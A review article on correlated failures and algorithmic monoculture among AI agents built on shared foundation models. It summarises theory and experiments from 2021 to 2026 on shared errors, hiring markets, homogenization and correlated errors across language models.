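# Correlated failures among AI agents built on the same foundation models

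## The problem as posed in 2025, and how shared errors change risk

Correlated failure among AI agents means that agents go wrong on the same cases more often than they would if each failed independently. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with instructions and tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files. The underlying model is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, which other people adapt to many uses. An airline's customer-service agent and a bank's fraud-checking agent may look unrelated but run on the same foundation model. If that model misreads a certain kind of sentence, both agents will probably misread it.

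*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long technical report published in February 2025 for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists correlated failures as an open problem for a world with many interacting agents. It argues, in a single paragraph, that cutting-edge models are expensive to train and extra scale keeps improving the results, so only well-resourced organisations can make them and few exist. If the trend continues, many agents will run on a small number of similar models and share their failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. The premise about cost has held up so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at this pace the largest training runs would exceed $1 billion by 2027.

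The problem could extend beyond agents that use the same model, because developers draw on heavily overlapping training data and may come to train new models on text that older models generated. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) adds that most language models have similar architectures and go through similar training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hammond's group raised the empirical question of how much separately built models have in common, but did not measure it.

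They also make the argument in terms of a network, in which every agent and every model is a dot and a line connects each agent to the model it runs on. Most dots have a line or two, while a handful of models, the hubs, have an enormous number. The technical term for this is a "highly non-uniform degree distribution", where a dot's degree is the number of lines it has. A fault in a hub reaches every agent connected to it, while a fault peculiar to one agent affects only that agent and whoever depends on it.

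Hammond and colleagues cautioned in a footnote that new developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, had very recently produced cheaper models with state-of-the-art performance. If good models become cheap, there may be many of them. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and found that nearly all relied on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. These agents may be less alike than this suggests, because each family contains several models and nine of the 30 products let customers choose between providers. The selection also favoured large companies, so smaller agents may look different.

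Hammond's group proposed four responses:

- diversify the agents and the models under them;
- monitor agents for correlated behaviour;
- introduce new technologies and model updates gradually, so that a fault shows itself before it reaches every user;
- study what predicts that two agents will behave alike.

The last of these matters for the first, because a buyer who wants diversity has to know where to find it. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the number of providers may be a poor guide to diversity, since models from different companies can behave more alike than their labels suggest. Hammond and colleagues also wanted better records of which applications depend on which models and datasets. Without such records, an operator may not know that two of its suppliers use the same model.

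This situation is usually called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or, in a wider sense, on systems with shared components. In the opposite case, polyculture, they use different algorithms with independent errors. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) notes that the comparison with farming had long been common in writing on computer security. It also cites two legal scholars, Citron and Pasquale, who had applied the comparison to lenders whose credit assessment methods converged and then failed together when the economy worsened.

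### Errors that spread, and agents that collude

A group of agents may make the same mistake because one agent made it first and passed it on, which can look like correlated failure from the outside. Hammond and colleagues treat this separately, as error propagation, and illustrate it with a small experiment on 100 BuzzFeed news articles. The language model GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite the researchers tested how well GPT-3.5 could answer the questions from the new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite built on the previous version, including any damage to it, so a check between two steps could stop the damage from spreading. Correlated failure requires no contact between agents, so two that never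 exchange a message can still fail on the same input.

Reid and colleagues make the same distinction for agents inside a single organisation. In "monoculture collapse", agents on similar models share a weakness from the start. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors during discussion. In their hypothetical example of monoculture collapse, a bank runs five specialised fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, and fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents would pass the transactions even if they could not communicate, and the system would report high confidence because they all agree.

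The two are easy to confuse because the field uses its terms loosely. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists half a dozen names for AI systems becoming alike, including "algorithmic monoculture", "outcome homogenization" and "artificial hivemind". The paper itself uses "homogenization" for a failure that emerges from interactions between agents.

Collusion, as Hammond and colleagues use the term, is cooperation among agents where people do not want it, as when pricing agents that should compete keep prices high together. Unlike in correlated failure, the agents' behaviour depends on what they stand to gain from acting together. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) separates "primary" monoculture, the similarity that language models show when nothing rewards them for agreeing or disagreeing, from "strategic" monoculture, which appears because they are rewarded for matching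 one another. An experimenter can tell the two apart by removing the reward and seeing how much similarity is left. Correlated failure, as Hammond and colleagues define it, is of the primary kind, so a rule against collusion would not address it.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, both fail on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cases. To allow for shared errors, statisticians use the correlation ρ, which is 0 when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they coincide exactly. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the mathematics, which also serves to model loans that default together. Write p for each agent's failure rate. Once the first agent has failed, the second fails with probability p + (1−p)ρ. Multiplying by p, the chance that the first one fails, gives

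probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1−p).

With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, that is 1% plus 4.5%, or 5.5%. Put the other way round, the failure of one agent raises the chance that the other has failed too from 10% to 55%. The full picture for two agents looks like this:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Neither fails | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |
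| Average number of failures per case | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The bottom row shows that correlation adds no failures but concentrates them in the same cases, so there are more cases in which every agent works and more in which every agent fails. This effect grows with the size of the group. Among 100 such agents, an average of ten fail on any given case, whatever the value of ρ. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation is 3, so a case on which 30 fail would be extremely rare. At ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 21.

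The same mathematics gives an effective number of agents: how many independent agents would carry as much information as the group does. When N agents have an average correlation ρ, the variance of their averaged answer is 1 + (N−1)ρ times what it would be for N independent agents. Dividing N by that factor gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, the effective number of agents is 1.33 for two agents, 1.82 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred, and it never reaches 2. In general, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Multiplying it by ρ gives Nρ/(1 − ρ + Nρ), which is never more than 1 because ρ is at most 1.

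Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with roughly 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates.

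This ceiling applies to the precision of an average. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that a majority vote can keep improving after the effective number has stalled. Suppose, as before, that agents fail 10% of the time with ρ = 0.5. If they all copy one common answer on half of all occasions and answer independently on the other half, a vote among very many of them is almost always right on the independent half and wrong on a tenth of the copied half. It therefore fails on 5% of cases, half the rate of a single agent. The same p and ρ can also arise because cases vary in difficulty, with nearly every agent failing on a few cases and almost none failing on most. If the difficulty follows a beta distribution, one of the patterns that Hisakado and colleagues analyse, a very large vote fails on nearly 8% of cases. The correlation between pairs of agents is therefore useful, but it does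 not determine how well a large group will do. In both examples the error rate stays well above zero however many agents are added, whereas it would approach zero if they were independent.

### Where bunching matters

Shared errors most obviously weaken redundancy, the practice of having a second agent check the first. An operator who multiplies two 10% failure rates expects both agents to fail on one case in a hundred, but if their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both fail on one in eighteen. Real agents can do worse. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, from the French company Mistral, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Some of that overlap may come from errors passed along in the handoff, or from hard tasks.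 But the association weakened significantly when the second agent ran on a different model, which suggests that the shared model caused part of it.

Shared errors weaken majority votes in a similar way. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the failures of three voting agents into those with a shared cause, which makes all three fail at once, and independent failures, which are the only ones voting can reduce.

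In markets, which have no designated backup, the damage depends on how many participants err at the same moment. A hundred investment funds that sell by mistake on the same morning may move a price a long way, whereas the same sales spread over a hundred days would hardly move it. The new price then affects everyone's next decision, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that errors can therefore compound over time. Shared infrastructure has the same weakness. Staufer and colleagues list service outages, price changes and lapses in safety as faults that one model provider could pass to many products at once. A hospital can probably manage for a day without its scheduling agent, but it will find this harder if the agents at its pharmacy and its suppliers stop on the same day.

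In other settings, bunching makes no difference or even helps. If a thousand people use a travel-booking agent and each mistake costs one of them $50, the expected total is the same whether the mistakes come one at a time or all together. Correlation helps when a job has several steps and fails if any one of them fails. In the table above, at least one of the two agents fails on 19% of cases when their errors are independent, but on only 14.5% at ρ = 0.5. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves the general result that positive dependence of this sort never makes a chain of steps less reliable than independence would, or a set of backups more reliable.

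The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that agents built on the same base model "may" fail together and that evidence from deployed systems "remains limited".

There are also good reasons to share a model. The cost of training it is spread over every copy, which may run to millions. Reid and colleagues note that making agents different takes resources and gives up the easier maintenance and greater predictability that come with a standard. Staufer and colleagues see a gain for safety testing as well, since evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. When someone finds a fault, the developer can repair it once and the repair reaches every agent that takes the update. (A botched repair travels by the same route, hence the advice to release updates gradually.)

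The shared model may also be better than the alternatives. Suppose it fails on 5% of cases and two copies always fail together, so a second copy adds no protection. Two fully independent agents would do better as a pair only if each failed on fewer than about 22% of cases (the square root of 5%). An operator whose only alternatives fail more often than that does better with the shared model, at least when counting only its own failures. Whether that choice is good for everyone when all operators make it is a separate question, which Kleinberg and Raghavan took up in 2021.

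## 2021 and 2022: the first theory and the first tests

In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan found, in a simple model of hiring, that a shared algorithm can do harm under normal conditions, even when it works as designed and outperforms every alternative. Earlier warnings about monoculture had mostly concerned unexpected events that make a method everyone relies on fail everywhere.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but visible to neither. Each firm relies on an imperfect ranking of the candidates, which it can either make itself, say by asking a recruiter, or take from an outside vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate on average, but if both firms use it they get the same list, whereas two recruiters make independent errors. One firm, chosen at random, hires the top candidate on its list, and the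 other then hires the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

The theorem requires rankings to have two properties:

- **Preference for the first position.** Suppose two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best. The first name on either list must then be worth more, on average, than the second name on that list.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that goes second must do better, on average, when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. A less accurate rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

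If the second firm uses a copy of its rival's list, it always gets the second name. If it uses its own list, it gets the first name whenever the two lists have different names at the top. Because of the preference for the first position, the second firm prefers its own list when the two are equally accurate.

As the shared ranking improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it would earn the same with either the shared ranking or its own recruiters. Both firms would earn more if they both used their recruiters, because each would then face a weaker competitor. If the shared ranking improves very slightly further, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, although both would still be better off with their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver down.

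An illustration with three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1, shows the sizes involved. The rankings follow a Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings for which both properties always hold. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's weight by 0.5 if the ranking is private and by 0.46 if it is shared. For a private ranking, the correct order has weight 1, an order with one inverted pair 0.5, and the complete reversal 0.125. Dividing each weight by the total for all six orders, 2.625, gives the probabilities. A private list puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared list does so 60% of the time. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

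| This firm's ranking | Rival's ranking | If it goes first | If it goes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | 2.429 | 2.054 | 2.241 |
| Shared | Private | 2.472 | 2.082 | 2.277 |
| Private | Shared | 2.429 | 2.029 | 2.229 |
| Shared | Shared | 2.472 | 2.000 | 2.236 |

Adopting the shared ranking benefits a firm whether its rival has not adopted it (2.277 against 2.241) or has (2.236 against 2.229). Both firms therefore adopt it and end up with 2.236, less than the 2.241 they started from, even if nothing unusual happens. The firm that hires first gains 0.043 from the more accurate list, but the second loses 0.054 because it gets the runner-up on the same list. The best candidate is left without a job 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% when both rankings are private. If the shared list puts that person last, both firms pass them over, with no second ranking to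 correct the error.

The loss is also small, about a quarter of one percent, and it appears only if the shared factor lies between roughly 0.450 and 0.468. Above that range, a firm whose rival has adopted the shared list does better to keep its recruiter. Below it, the shared list is good enough that both firms gain.

### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example, with normally distributed errors, in which the loss is about 4%. Under Plackett-Luce, a common ranking model, they find that sharing does no harm. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the hire produces, sharing can turn a positive total into a negative one.

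Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) later proved, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half the total value they could achieve by coordinating, for any number of firms and any number of ranking sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the author of the 2021 paper is Jon Kleinberg.)

The proof compares the firms' own choices with the best possible arrangement. When firms choose for themselves, some people will already have gone to a firm earlier in the queue than the one that hires them in the best arrangement. If those people account for at least half the best arrangement's value, the firms have already secured that half. Otherwise, more than half the value lies in people who are still free when the firm that hires them in the best arrangement gets its turn. Each firm could get such a person, or someone at least as good on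 average, by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms together must already be getting more than half the best arrangement's value.

The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A source with a systematic bias may break the second assumption. If the right order is only guaranteed to be at least half as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises from 2 to 5, and with no guarantee the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A factor of 2 would be a heavy loss, but the example that comes close to it is contrived. Only two candidates in an enormous pool are worth anything, and the shared list reliably identifies one of them and gives no useful information about the other.

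*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a larger market in which applicants also choose among firms. Each firm scores every applicant, and a score is the applicant's true value plus a random error. Firms make offers to everyone above a bar, which settles at the level that fills all the jobs, and applicants take the offer they like best. If the firms score independently, an applicant's highest score determines whether they get an offer. With enough firms, nearly every applicant's highest score includes about the same error, so true value determines who clears the bar. Together the firms hire almost exactly the best applicants, even though no single firm judges especially well. If the firms share a score, each applicant has only one error, so adding firms does not improve the quality of the hires.

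Applicants do better on average under the shared score. Anyone who scores high enough for one firm scores high enough for all of them and can take their first choice. The same number of people end up without a job, but more of them are strong applicants who had one unlucky score. The shared score also removes most of the advantage of people who can send many applications.

The result about quality depends on very large errors being rare. If they are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and independent firms can end up hiring almost at random. Peng and Garg also ran a test on census data in which five firms ranked people by predicted income. In Texas, using five different prediction models together beat using each of the five alone in 47 of 50 trials. In California, it did so in only 19 trials, though it beat the average single model in 44.

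Real firms also have to decide whom to interview. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms that share an algorithm tend to interview the same applicants, which hurts both firms and applicants, unless the firms can see how many rivals are interviewing each person. The platform that supplies the algorithm could give them this information.

### Failing the same people

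Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, shifted attention from the firms to the people whom the algorithms judge. They call it a systemic failure when every system a person deals with fails that person. Less accurate systems will produce more of these by chance alone, so the paper measures outcome homogenization as a ratio:

homogenization = observed rate of systemic failure / product of the systems' separate failure rates.

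If two systems fail the same 5% of people, and independent failures would overlap for only 1%, the ratio is 5. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

The ratio depends on how accurate the systems are as well as on how correlated their errors are. For two systems with the same failure rate p, it equals 1 + ρ(1−p)/p, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives a ratio of 5.5 when each system fails 10% of people, but only 1.5 when each fails half of them. Comparisons of the ratio are safest between systems that are about equally accurate.

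"Picking on the Same Person" proposes the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often. The paper also widened the term "monoculture" to include different systems that share parts, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan had used it to mean a single algorithm.

The first experiment tested the effect of shared training data. The researchers trained simple models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance, from US census records and other datasets. In one condition, all the models learned from the same people's records; in the other, each model learned from different people drawn from the same population. Sharing the records raised homogenization across three datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions,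 so the comparison was fair, but checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The overlap was also much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1, so an audit of groups alone could miss it.

Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. In the image experiments, models had to identify whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings and whether they were wearing necklaces. Some models used CLIP, a foundation model for images, either leaving it unchanged and training a small classifier on top ("probing") or adjusting all of it ("fine-tuning"). Others had the same architecture but were trained from scratch. The hypothesis predicted the least homogenization for the models trained from scratch, but they showed the most. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these models all learned the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs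 because they were trained on nothing else, while CLIP's much broader training kept the other models from doing so.

Among the models that did use CLIP, probing produced more homogenization than fine-tuning, as predicted. Probing also produced the most homogenization in tests with the language model RoBERTa. But a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, produced no more homogenization than fine-tuning, so the number of shared parameters is a poor predictor of shared failures. The experiments compared using one foundation model with using none, or compared different ways of adapting the same model. They did not compare using one foundation model with using several, which is the choice an operator of AI agents usually faces.

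A follow-up, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), examined nine commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of texts. On all eleven datasets, competing systems failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, all three systems failed on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected from their separate error rates if errors were independent. Improving individual products did not reduce these shared failures much. When Amazon's sentiment system improved between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 cases in one dataset that every system had been getting wrong, but introduced 78 new shared failures.

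It is much less clear that monoculture was the cause. Hard cases make even independent systems fail together. Two dermatologists judging photographs of skin lesions, who shared no software, overlapped even more in their errors than two diagnostic models did. But difficulty would have to vary a great deal to explain all the shared failures, with about a quarter of the examples in the commercial datasets some 3.5 times as hard as average. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components explained the rest, because the companies disclosed too little about how they had built the systems. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Toups adds that the team also did not know who used the systems, so it could not trace the effect on people's lives.

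### The case against the worry

Raghavan, who helped prove the original theorem, later defended monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The paper rejects the objection that monoculture shuts more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even when firms share a ranking, someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by the next, because the runner-up moves to the top of the list once the favourite has gone. Under independent rankings, even a candidate whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite.

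Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the 2022 and 2023 papers, argues that people already lose something when software screens out their application before a human reads it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that wider screening is of little value to applicants unless it changes who gets the jobs. If they are right, a high homogenization ratio at the screening stage is a poor guide to how many people will end up unemployed, though it may still help predict who they will be.

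They do accept an objection about information. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model and Peng and Garg's model both show that independent algorithms bring more evidence to the market than a single algorithm of the same quality. Independent algorithms also explore more. If everyone uses one system and it underrates someone early on, that person may never get a chance to prove it wrong, but a separate system might try them. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that always choose what currently looks best are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the best option than one group that pools everything it learns.

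They answer that a shared algorithm can combine many separate ones. In their simulations of hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' independent estimates picked the best people. Firms acting separately did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They concede that combining algorithms may be impractical, because someone has to build every component and collect the information for each. The components must also differ enough to be worth combining. Kohli's nine language models, which were worth about two independent ones, suggest that this is hard to arrange. Even a good combination changes only how often the shared algorithm is wrong, and each error still affects everyone who uses it.

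Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, still treats monoculture as a problem to solve. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several models that rarely fail together. Repeating the training can help a great deal if the errors come from randomness in training, but not if they come from gaps in the data. For example, if a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. If it includes nobody, no number of models trained on that sample will learn anything about the group. With 5,000 people, the chance falls below 1%.

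The argument that the same number of people lose out works only because a person who takes one job is no longer available for another. How much of this applies to AI agents therefore depends largely on whether a similar limit exists. There is none in fraud checking, where any number of banks' agents can miss the same transaction. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about film awards. Every jury can honour the same actor, so juries with a shared ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize.

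But the 2021 theorem also depends on the two firms being unable to hire the same candidate. If both could hire the best one, neither would have to move down the list, and both would gain from the more accurate ranking. A thousand companies with the same customer-service model are not competing to answer the same questions, so the theorem gives no reason to think they will answer worse on average. Agents competing for something scarce, such as an underpriced share, are much more like the two firms.

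The point about information carries over more easily, because a second opinion from the same model adds little in any field. The finding on shared training data does too, although it comes from small models and tables of personal records. The incentive to adopt is also similar, since an operator picking the best model for itself has little reason to consider how its choice affects everyone else's risk. The bound of 2 does not apply to the shared security weaknesses that worried Hammond and colleagues, because it limits the loss in the average quality of hires, in a model that leaves out sudden shocks.

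## 2025 and 2026: do different language models make the same mistakes?

The 2022 experiments did not settle whether an operator gains any independence by adding a second language model from a different company. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using models available up to 2024. Two of their three datasets came from public leaderboards, which give many models the same multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés suited each of 30 job descriptions (1,800 pairs), and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves for comparison.

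Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. A HELM question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random choice would produce 13% agreement, and the average was 42%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded chance. One HELM pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

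Coming from the same company raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture, which only the Hugging Face data recorded, added about 8. Both results fit the component-sharing hypothesis of 2022. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the regression controlled for these factors. On HELM, the regression implies that two models from different companies agree on 60% of their joint errors if both have average accuracy, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies will therefore tend to pick models that make the same mistakes.

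Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models of similar age from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, compares the agreement between two models with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

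A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models would. The measure uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

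### Judges and job applicants

Developers often use one language model to mark the answers of another. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. For example, a judge might get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, while a weaker model gets those 20 and another 20 wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of the shared 20, the judge marks those 12 as correct, and the weaker model scores 72% instead of 60%. In the leaderboard data, judges overrated less accurate models in this way, especially those from their own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot recognise the right answer to a question it got wrong. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on written answers from 39 models and found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy.

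In the other test, each firm ranked the applicants for the same job description and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75^20, or 0.3%. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got none. This gap overstates the harm, since firms agree partly because some applicants suit the job better. Twenty perfect recruiters would all choose the same quarter and leave 75% of applicants without an interview.

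Kim and colleagues also ran a version with 30 firms, each filling one job from a pool of 60 applicants. As Peng and Garg had predicted, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. The firms hired the best people when they used the newest model from each AI company. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models, but they were also more accurate, which mattered more here.

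In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) take a middle position in the debate over exclusion. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all turned down the same person. Even rewording the instructions to a single model produced some variety.

### How much question difficulty explains

Kim and colleagues warned that their measure ignored differences in difficulty between questions. Goel and colleagues had checked for this, found models only slightly more alike on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used largely the same leaderboard data and reached a different conclusion. Garg had co-written the 2025 study and Raghavan the 2021 theorem, so both had helped to build the case they were now questioning.

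A claim that models agree too much requires a null model, an assumption about how much independent models would agree. The 2025 studies allowed for differences in accuracy between models but assumed that all questions are equally hard. To see why this assumption matters, suppose two models answer 100 easy questions, on which each has a 10% chance of failing, and 100 hard ones, on which each has a 90% chance. On any given question, the two models fail independently.

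| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of each model | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Joint failures, allowing for difficulty | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Joint failures, ignoring difficulty | 25 | 25 | 50 |

An analyst who knows only that each model fails half the time expects 50 joint failures. The actual number is 82, an error correlation of 0.64. An analyst who separates the easy questions from the hard ones expects 82 and finds no excess. If there were 75 joint failures, the first analyst would still report a strong correlation, while the second would say that the models fail together less often than independent models would. The correlation in this example comes entirely from mixing easy and hard questions, even though the models are no more alike on the hard questions than on the easy ones. The check by Goel and colleagues therefore does not settle the matter.

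Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. Suppose that on every HELM question, three-quarters of the models that erred chose the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two independent models that both erred would then choose the same wrong option 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues observed.

Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each item two numbers: d, which is higher for easier items, and a, which says how much ability matters. The predicted chance of a correct response is

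Φ(aθ + d),

where Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. They treated each answer option as an item, so that a tempting wrong option could have its own difficulty. They then subtracted the predicted probability from what each model actually did, and measured how strongly these residuals correlated between models. When they held d equal for all items, the correlations came out slightly higher than with the earlier methods. When they let d vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

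The method can hide real similarity between models because it infers a question's difficulty from how many models fail it. Its results therefore don't establish that the models are much less alike than the 2025 studies suggested. If ten copies of one model all failed the same half of the questions, the method would rate those questions as nearly impossible and the others as trivial. It would then predict every result almost perfectly, leaving no residuals to correlate, and the ten copies would look independent. Their shared weakness would be detectable only if the sample also included models that got some of the "impossible" questions right.

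Jo and colleagues saw this happen on HELM. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them were only noise, but as they added other companies' models, OpenAI's models began to look correlated. They got the same result with 40 models of one simple type, trained to predict incomes from census records. Those models looked unrelated until other types were added.

They also proved that a flexible enough null model can account for any correlation. With three models, each question has eight possible results, from all right to all wrong. Suppose the null model assigns each question a hidden type that corresponds to its result, such as "the first two models fail and the third succeeds". The type then determines each model's result, so the models count as independent once the type is known. For m models, 2^m types are always enough. In practice, the researchers drove the residual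 correlations on both leaderboards towards zero by giving each model up to 64 separate abilities.

An analyst therefore has to justify what the null model may explain. It can reasonably account for question difficulty, but it should not include a category of "questions that OpenAI's models get wrong" if the aim is to find out whether OpenAI's models are alike. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several defensible null models on a varied set of AI models and investigating why any results differ. They tried a null model that allowed two abilities. On Hugging Face, the AI models formed two clusters that matched neither their overall accuracy nor their strengths by subject, but lined up better with their developer and model family. The researchers conclude that this leaderboard shows some monoculture. On HELM, the models fell along a single line from weak to strong, so they may be independent,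 or they may be too similar to determine this from the data.

All this undermines the inference from agreement between models to a shared cause, such as common training data, but it does not reduce the number of joint failures. In the example above, both models fail on 82 questions whichever null model is used, and an operator who uses one to check the other is unprotected on all 82. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. A model trained on something else might help if the models fail together because they learned from the same text, but not if the questions are hard for any system with the same information. The difficulty estimates come entirely from language models, so "hard" here does not mean hard for people.

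Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model, whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of legal knowledge, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

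### Forecasting errors, and whether people absorb them

People who consult similar models before making up their minds could adopt the errors those models share. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from about the same generation as the models in the 2025 studies. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. These errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. The three models were therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula for the effective number (Spiro gives 1.3). Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but when Spiro removed the questions where this seemed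 likely, the correlation was 0.78.

The choice of null model matters here too, because both models' errors depend on the same outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes them in the same direction. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knows anything about the events. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier research on different questions. All three models put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

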